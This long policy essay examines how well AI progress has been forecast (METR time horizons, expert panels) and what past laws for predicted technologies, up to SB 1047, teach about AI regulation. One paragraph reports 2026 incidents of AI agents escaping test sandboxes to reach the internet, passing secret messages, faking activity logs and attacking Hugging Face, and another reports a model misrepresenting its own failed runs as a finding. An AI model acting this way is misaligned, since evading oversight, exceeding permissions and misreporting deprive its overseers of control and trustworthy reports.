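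The institute then set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions for comparison. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
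| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
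| Year in which AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Every error in the table is an underestimate of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. *AI 2027*, the best-known aggressive scenario, also held up better than its critics expected, with events so far moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described. But its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

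Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the early stage of exponential growth, when a rise from 2% to 4% on a test looks trivial but is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

This is good evidence that people underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence about forecasting in general, because eighteen months is shorter than the horizon Amodei proposed and most of the questions were about test scores and revenue. Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on growth or employment by now. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

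Forecasters have sometimes been very accurate over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench was the only test of a dangerous ability in the set, and the miss came a few months before Mythos.

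Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. He pointed out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that, on one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, forecasts rapid progress but is wary of basing laws on forecasts. At the start of 2025 he predicted that, within the year, AI models would rank by some measures among the best human programmers, begin to automate a meaningful part of the work inside AI companies and discover new mathematics. Later that year he judged that each had happened "in some way or another", while admitting that sceptics could still easily dismiss the results. This was his own assessment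 of his predictions, but mathematical results from 2026 have since removed most of the doubt about the one on mathematics.

Ball also wrote in 2025 that cyber risks would become real "by the end of 2026 or so". Mythos arrived about eight months before that. His full forecast also required malicious users of AI to cause trouble that ordinary Americans would notice, and the government to do very little about it. The June executive order makes the last part doubtful. He guessed that the first systems to force a rethink of most institutions would arrive between 2029 and 2035, a range too wide for a legislator to plan much around, and said he would not be surprised to be wrong in either direction.

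AI systems may soon make forecasts cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions, meaning questions about how one event would change the chance of another, are still an open problem. Legislators need answers to these most, because they want to know how much a given rule would reduce the risk.

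### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely used trend line in AI forecasting comes from METR, which measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can manage by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

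1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length.
4. It reads off the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

In its simplest form, the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

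OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is the latest version of the measurements and uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Its main result, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

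Even people who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. Around the start of 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, and she explained the miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is at the top of her range, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

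Forecasts two to three years ahead depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, threefold growth would give about 62 hours after three years, or a week and a half of work. Tenfold growth would give nearly 2,300 hours, which is more than a working year. Both forecasts extend a real trend, but a regulator would probably want quite different rules for each.

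The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would move the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months if horizons grow tenfold a year, and by about nine months if they grow threefold.

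The longest tasks are the least well measured. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its task set in January 2026, only five of the 31 long tasks had times from people who had done them, and the rest had estimated times. As models improve, the trend depends more on these long tasks.

### The case against extrapolation

Critics mostly accept that test scores have risen as fast as the charts show, but they doubt that the scores are a good measure of how well AI can do real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, and most jobs are very different.

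The best data on this point come from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time in research at OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For September 2026, Naam's figures put the extrapolated task length for the best model at nearly 27 hours, while OpenAI's researchers were seeing about 12 minutes.

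The gap is real, but the 80% measure probably exaggerates it. If a quarter of the requests people make at work were impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, no model could succeed 80% of the time at any task length, and even a very able model would have an 80% horizon of zero. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is well ahead. OpenAI's figures are also better when the required success rate is lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of the harder coding tasks in running models efficiently.

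Epoch AI tried a more direct comparison by giving models its own staff's work and marking the results as it would mark an employee's. The best models met 65% of the criteria, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts as failing the task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that newer models did not pass either. But Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could already do it.

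In METR's latest round, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. A regulator should therefore expect forecasts to work best for abilities that a computer can check. These include hacking, because an exploit either works or fails, but not making a pathogen, which requires laboratory work. This may partly explain why cyber capabilities came before biological ones.

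The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest case against extrapolation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations each advance at their own speed. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and power companies to be slow to hand important decisions to AI for similar reasons, and safety rules to slow them further. On this view, large effects on society will take decades even if the models improve every month, so governments have time to respond to them as they appear.

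In later replies the two authors explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with their main opponents, the team behind *AI 2027*. Both sides expected models to reach top scores on most existing tests soon but thought the same models might still fail at mundane tasks, which describes 2026 fairly well. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone soon built and deployed a system that could do nearly everything people can.

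Their record on predicting AI's abilities is more mixed. The essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, but AI forecasters now at least match the best of them. The argument about slow adoption has held up better, though it applies less to attackers than to hospitals, because criminals can use a hacking tool without a procurement process or a safety case. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. This works only if defenders get access first and fix the flaws in time.

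Trends can also break. The most important break so far came in 2024, when progress sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once a newer training method took up a large share of spending, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. Progress could accelerate further if AI speeds up AI research. A METR study in November suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Lawmakers can't check this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that competitors wouldn't see it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

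### How accurate a forecast each kind of rule needs

Legislators need the least foresight for a transparency law. They have to be right that the most capable models will become dangerous in some way that outsiders should know about, but they don't have to predict how or when, because developers report whatever they find. If the danger arrives three years later than expected, companies will have done some paperwork earlier than necessary.

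A conditional rule imposes duties only when a stated trigger occurs, so its drafters need to choose the right trigger but don't need to predict exactly when it will occur. A rule written in 2023 to start when a model could help make a biological weapon might well have stayed inactive through the Mythos episode. Drafters can reduce this risk by listing several dangers, if there is a working test for each.

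Mandatory testing before release requires a rough date for when an ability will arrive, because officials must hire staff and build the tests beforehand. If that takes two years and forecasts are accurate to within a year, officials need to start three years before the expected date to be safe. It is probably better to err on the early side, since capabilities have mostly arrived sooner than forecasters predicted. Forecasters have also been poor at predicting the order in which dangers appear, so a testing body should probably be able to move its staff from one danger to another.

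A compute threshold relies on a roughly fixed relationship between training computation and danger. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with fewer than 4 × 10^24 three years later. Drafters who set a threshold therefore have to forecast algorithmic efficiency as well as capabilities, or give someone the power to change the threshold.

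Detailed rules about particular safeguards or harms depend most on forecasts, because their authors must know what form the danger will take. Amodei conceded in June 2026 that this form had not been clear in 2023 and 2024, and that laws written then ran a high risk of imposing pointless duties while missing the main sources of danger. He had correctly predicted the pace of AI and, in cybersecurity, the timing, but he still didn't think that would have been enough to write detailed rules.

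## What has happened when laws were written for a predicted technology?

Long before AI, governments wrote rules for technologies that barely existed or did not exist yet. In 1995 Utah passed a law for online contracts, but almost nobody used it. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to start selling electric cars by 1998, but it relaxed the order before it took effect and reached its original target 18 years late. Most of the rules that lasted set a goal and let an agency change how to meet it. The closest test for AI is SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models. The governor vetoed it, so later events can show whether the forecasts behind it were right, but not what effects it would have had.

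### Overfitted rules

Statisticians call a model overfitted when it matches the data used to build it so closely that it predicts new data badly. For example, if a child's height is measured on ten birthdays, a simple curve fitted to the measurements will miss most of them slightly but give a sensible estimate for the eleventh birthday. A formula with ten adjustable numbers can match every measurement exactly, including the errors, and may then predict that the child will be four metres tall next year.

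A law is fitted to the future its drafters have in mind. Drafters who trust a single forecast choose the rule that would leave the least harm and cost in that future. More cautious drafters consider many possible futures, weight the remaining harm and cost in each by its probability, and choose the rule with the lowest total. The first method overfits the rule whenever the best rule for the forecast works badly in other futures that were reasonably likely. Drafters can also be too cautious. A law that only requires AI to be "safe" fits every future but gives developers little guidance.

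A forecast can be wrong about which technology succeeds, when it arrives, or what harm it causes. A law written for the wrong technology may go unused. If the date is wrong, companies can be left with duties they can't meet. Being wrong about the harm is probably worst for safety, because companies then spend their effort on minor dangers while everyone feels protected.

Legislators can't test a law against future technology before passing it. The nearest substitute is to examine how past laws written for a predicted technology turned out.

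### Utah's digital signatures

In the mid-1990s a seller on the internet had no reliable way to tell who a buyer was. Digital signatures seemed to solve this problem. The signer has a private key and a mathematically linked public key. Software condenses the document into a short code and transforms that code with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that nobody has altered the document since. A company called a certification authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to a named person.

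Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. The act set up a system of certification authorities, online databases and public-key encryption for signing electronic documents in a legally binding way (Biddle, *Misplaced Priorities*). Its supporters predicted that strangers would make contracts online using certificates issued by these authorities. They also thought that certification authorities would not emerge without legislation, because the authorities' liability was uncertain and possibly immense (Biddle 1997, *Legislating Market Winners*).

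Governments including Oregon, California, Chile and Germany soon used the law as a model or began to, according to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*. But Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, found that the number of internet contracts that relied on such certificates was trivially small, "if not actually zero". Shops took credit cards instead, checked billing addresses and ran software to detect fraud. Businesses that regularly traded with each other agreed on their own security rules in advance. One exception was the electricity industry, where companies used certificates to reserve transmission capacity because federal regulators had set up a system that required them.

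Utah's legislators were right that public-key cryptography would matter, but wrong about what people would use it for. Browsers were already using it to encrypt connections to websites, without asking the user to sign anything. This kind of mistake is easy to make with a general technology and hard to see in advance. A forecast that "public-key cryptography will be essential to online commerce" would have proved accurate, but the law based on it still failed.

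Legislators revised the Act quickly. The repeal bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, lists the histories of 29 sections. In 1996, a year after passing the Act, the legislature rewrote 18 of them and added another four, and by the time of the repeal only two still had their 1995 text. These revisions corrected details but kept the Act's design. In 2000 the legislature also adopted a more general law, under which nobody may refuse to recognise a signature "solely because it is in electronic form" (Utah Legislature's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000)). That law applies equally to a typed name, a scanned signature or a method not yet invented.

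The older Act stayed in force for another six years. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, the governor signed the repeal in March 2006 and it took effect that May. The Act probably did little direct damage, because it allowed digital signatures without requiring them. Winn worried about subtler harm, since laws written for contracts between strangers could interfere with the private systems that businesses really wanted.

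### California's electric cars

In September 1990, California's air pollution agency, the Air Resources Board, ordered the seven largest carmakers in the state to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. General Motors had shown an electric prototype that January, and the board had concluded that carmakers could sell such cars in quantity before the end of the decade.

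The board specified an outcome, a car with no exhaust emissions, and let the companies choose the technology. In practice only battery cars could meet the rule, and a panel of experts correctly told the board in 1995 that the batteries weren't ready. In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In return, the seven companies agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country.

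The board changed the rule again in 1998, 2001, 2003 and 2008. The 1998 change let carmakers meet up to six of the ten percentage points with very clean petrol cars. Carmakers sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002. The board restarted it for 2005, giving credit for hybrids and for a small number of hydrogen fuel-cell cars. Few drivers ever bought fuel-cell cars, so the board's second prediction about technology was also wrong.

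The mandate fell far short of its own timetable. Zero-emission cars did not pass 10% of new sales in California until 2021, even counting plug-in hybrids. By 2023 they had reached about a quarter.

Carmakers still built a few thousand electric cars in the 1990s and early 2000s that they probably would not have built without the rule, and petrol cars became cleaner. The rule also created tradable credits, so a company that sold more electric cars than required could sell its surplus credits to one that sold too few. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, in the first quarter of 2013, and would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million it earned from these credits.

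California's contribution to the later boom is much less clear. Lithium-ion batteries, which made the cars practical, came from consumer electronics, where Sony first sold them in 1991. Subsidies from other governments also helped. I think the board was right about the direction of the technology, very wrong about the date, and able to correct the date because an agency had made the rule.

Easy revision also weakened the incentive to comply. A carmaker that invested heavily to meet the 1998 deadline got less for its money when the board dropped the deadline, and one that expected the board to back down had good reason to spend on lawyers instead of batteries.

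### Encryption for a machine that did not exist

Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, though no one was known to have such a computer at either time.

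Officials had to act before a quantum computer could break current encryption, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If a secret has to last x years, replacing the encryption takes y years and the machine arrives in z years, the government is too late whenever x + y > z. If a secret must last ten years and the encryption takes ten years to replace, the replacement has to start at least 20 years before the machine arrives.

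In May 2022 President Biden set a 2035 goal for removing as much as feasible of the risk that quantum computers could break existing encryption. That December Congress required federal agencies to list their vulnerable systems and plan to replace them. The statute defined the replacements as encryption methods that experts assess as not specifically vulnerable to either quantum or ordinary computers, but it didn't name any. NIST chose the methods, and in November 2024 it proposed discouraging some of the most common older ones after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035.

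NIST chose its quantum-resistant algorithms through an open competition in which cryptographers spent years attacking one another's designs. In July 2022 it picked four for standardisation and kept a few others under study, including one called SIKE. Within weeks, two researchers found an attack that broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST could drop SIKE itself, but if Congress had written it into the statute, as Utah had written a particular system of certificates into its law, removing it would have taken another act of Congress.

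The predicted dates for a quantum computer that can break current encryption could still prove wrong. The White House estimated in 2024 that switching federal agencies to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, and much of that would be wasted if nobody ever built such a computer. But officials knew from a mathematical result which encryption it would break and why, so they had to forecast only when it would be built.

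### SB 1047

SB 1047 was an attempt to regulate dangers that AI companies expected but had not yet seen. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed the final version at the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

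The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". It defined these as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same level of harm from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable severity.

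| When | Main duties on the developer |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a written safety protocol |
| Before release | Test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards |
| Every year | Review the protocol, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor |
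| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could sue to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. Fines applied when a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required large computing centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations.

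*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it had no licensing system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the late amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

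### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic wrote to California officials twice about the bill, which would have regulated the company and its main competitors. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, signed the first letter, though Amodei later described both as his.

In that letter, dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood. That version would have let the state sue over inadequate safety protocols before any harm had occurred, and would have created an agency to define what was adequate. Anthropic warned that the state might "simply be wrong about what is actually effective in preventing catastrophic risk". Anthropic's own policy supported this warning, because senior staff had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

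Anthropic proposed that the state require each developer to publish a protocol and punish developers for lying about it, but not dictate what the protocol said. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic also wanted developers to have 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

This regime was weaker than the mandatory pre-release testing Amodei had asked the Senate for a year earlier. Deterrence also works poorly for the dangers he described then. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its own worth, and a lawsuit can't help people who have already died. But the worry about locking bad practices into law was reasonable and matched the company's experience.

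Legislators adopted many of the changes, and Amodei signed a second letter on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Amodei still disliked the attorney general's power to act before harm and the state's role in setting requirements for auditors. He expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, and thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established good practices. He called for compulsory tests 22 months after this letter.

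So Amodei had qualified his two-to-three-year argument. He still wanted government to act before the danger arrived, but he wanted the first law to shape incentives and a detailed law to follow.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, but he had several objections to the bill's method.

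He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the state had a large economic stake in the decision.

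These objections are hard to satisfy together. A law that also covered small models would have imposed duties on many more companies, including the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. A law based on high-risk uses would have resembled the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not fit ChatGPT well. Newsom's strongest argument is against using size alone to decide who has duties.

### Was the threshold already out of date?

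Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 because he didn't have enough confidence in the timing or nature of the threat. He had said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect, catch their mistakes and backtrack. In mid-September 2024, between the final vote and the veto, OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which did all three. A year later Ball supported SB 53, the narrower law that followed. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that SB 1047 would have fixed thresholds in statute that "became outdated before the bill was even vetoed".

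His evidence was that o1 got much of its ability from computation used while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. In Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, published days after o1's release, he wrote that he would be surprised if either available version had used more than 10^26 operations in training. This was an informed guess, because OpenAI had not published the number. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about frontier rules in general.

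Ball is right about the measure but overstates how firmly the bill fixed the number. SB 1047 required a state agency to update both computation thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. But the agency could not change the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, except to adjust it for inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, however low the agency set the computation thresholds.

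Legislators had added the cost test to reassure small companies. An earlier version of the bill also covered any model likely to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which might well have included o1. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed the new test's clarity, because nobody could now say that the bill applied to more than a handful of big companies. But the amendment also made the bill a worse fit for the next model.

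Calling the threshold outdated understates its usefulness. Ball himself expected the leading companies to apply o1's methods to much larger models within months, which would bring those models back above the threshold. He also supported SB 53, even though it uses the same figure of 10^26. Amodei's 2026 proposal for compulsory testing also starts from a compute threshold.

### Which objections held up

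Later events have done the most to weaken the claim that the dangers were too speculative. Eight members of Congress from California had told Newsom that the dangers the bill addressed were hypothetical, and some technology executives had called them science fiction, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Claude Mythos Preview appeared 19 months after the veto, well within the one to three years that Amodei had given for serious misuse to become possible.

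In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally used a software flaw to get unauthorised access to the internet. They left one another secret messages on a message board, faked parts of their activity logs and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their own systems had acted without permission. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

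Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text makes this plausible but not certain. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, with no exception for internal tests. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that breaking into Hugging Face was far less serious than an attack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and had much to gain from being right.

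It is also unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its strictest duties had to be met by release, and OpenAI was still testing. The duties to secure a model and to be able to shut it down had to be met before training began, so they would have been in force. The bill required annual outside audits from January 2026, so an auditor might not have visited before June. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, which might have mattered more than any single clause.

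The Chamber of Commerce's objection that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts has also held up poorly, since the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks federal regulation would be better, and he could be right even though Congress has not passed any.

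Newsom's concern about small models has less support so far, because the companies in these incidents were among the largest developers. He could still prove right, since algorithms keep getting more efficient.

Anthropic's warning that the state might require the wrong precautions can't be tested, because nobody ever had to comply with the bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill. That description fits the July 2024 version better than the final one, which mostly let developers write their own protocols. Ball viewed that part of the bill more favorably, telling the Lawfare podcast after the veto that transparency about safety plans had been one of its good ideas.

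Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, made a political objection. He argued that a law against future risks is bound to be unpopular because it imposes burdens at once and brings benefits much later. He added that its supporters have to describe frightening scenarios, and lose credibility if these don't happen on time. Leicht thought that warnings about AI and biological weapons had already had this effect, and that SB 1047 had left an organised opposition ready for the next bill. He would have put the effort into government institutes that could build expertise.

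Despite that opposition, Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and by 2026 OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, was calling for SB 53 to be stronger. Leicht also conceded that his argument was weaker if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. But he was right that supporters of SB 1047 faced political opposition early, and the bill did not become law.

### The 95% problem

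Anthropic has had the same trouble with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets out which safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if the company gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95% of its compliance work will quite likely go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while it discovers that some of the biggest risks were never on the list. He said this had happened several times.

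The 95% is only an illustration, and he gave no examples that an outsider could check. He also runs a company that would have to comply with any new law, and regulated companies usually say that rules waste their time. Still, the admission is awkward for Anthropic, which had promoted the policy as a model for the industry. The people who wrote it knew the technology as well as anyone, had no opponents to bargain with and could rewrite it whenever they liked. If they overfitted their rules, legislators probably will too.

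Amodei used this experience to explain why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and preferred transparency laws at the time. But it can also support starting early. Anthropic learned which requirements were useless by applying them to real models. If it had waited until it could write a perfect list, it would have learned this later, with more dangerous models. The experience is a much stronger argument against rules that nobody can change than against rules written in advance.

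### Why some of these rules aged better

Utah's legislators required a particular technical design, which became useless once people chose a different way to do business. California's air board required a result, and Congress required the new encryption to have a certain property, so both rules could still work if a particular battery failed or an algorithm was broken. SB 1047 mixed the two approaches by specifying the harms and letting companies choose most of the precautions, but using a particular measure of computation and cost to decide which companies had any duties.

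The power to revise a rule helps only if someone is willing to question the rule's central assumption. Utah rewrote most of its Act within a year but still assumed that strangers would use certificates to sign contracts. The air board dropped its deadlines and NIST dropped candidate methods, but each kept its goal. SB 1047's agency could have changed the bill's threshold for computing operations, but not its assumption that dangerous models are expensive to train.

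The forecasts also had different foundations. Officials knew from Shor's result exactly which encryption a quantum computer would break. Legislators have no comparable way to know which dangerous ability an AI model will gain next, so AI is closer to the electric car, where people could see the direction of progress and argued about the date. However, the batteries came later than forecast, and regulators have time to relax a rule when a technology is late. Most AI forecasts have erred by predicting capabilities later than they arrived.

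Four cases are too few to show how often laws of this kind succeed. These four are well known partly because they went dramatically wrong or right, and a law that anticipated a technology without causing trouble would attract much less attention. The verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 2003, for example, the electric-car mandate looked like a plain failure.

The older cases also had different time horizons from Amodei's. California's air board was looking eight to thirteen years ahead, and Biden's target for encryption was thirteen years away. Utah's legislators thought they were regulating something that was about to happen. Only SB 1047 was aimed at roughly the next two to three years, and its most accurate part was its forecast of the danger.

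## How can a law identify AI systems that do not exist yet?

Lawmakers can describe a future AI system by how much computation went into training it, how big its developer is, how it performs in tests, or what abilities it has. Most of the frontier AI rules now in force use training computation, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. However, this measure goes out of date fastest. Tests of ability measure the danger much more directly, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the main American attempt to use such tests keeps them secret and makes them voluntary for developers.

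A law can fail by leaving out a dangerous model or by covering a harmless one. Drafters usually have to accept more of one error to reduce the other, and the balance shifts as AI changes, even if the law stays the same.

### Training computation

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training run and any later training by the developer.

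A regulator can roughly check the training computation a developer reports. For most language models, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the European threshold and a twentieth of the Californian one.

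California's law uses a threshold alone to determine whether a model is covered. European law presumes that a model above its threshold is covered, but the developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model based on its test results, number of users and other features. A badly chosen threshold therefore does less harm in Europe, provided that officials notice the smaller model in time.

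Both thresholds will cover many more models as developers buy more chips. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90% ranges). Even the low figures are large for rules aimed at the most advanced models. A regulator that had planned to study a dozen models closely would have to hire far more staff or inspect each model much less thoroughly.

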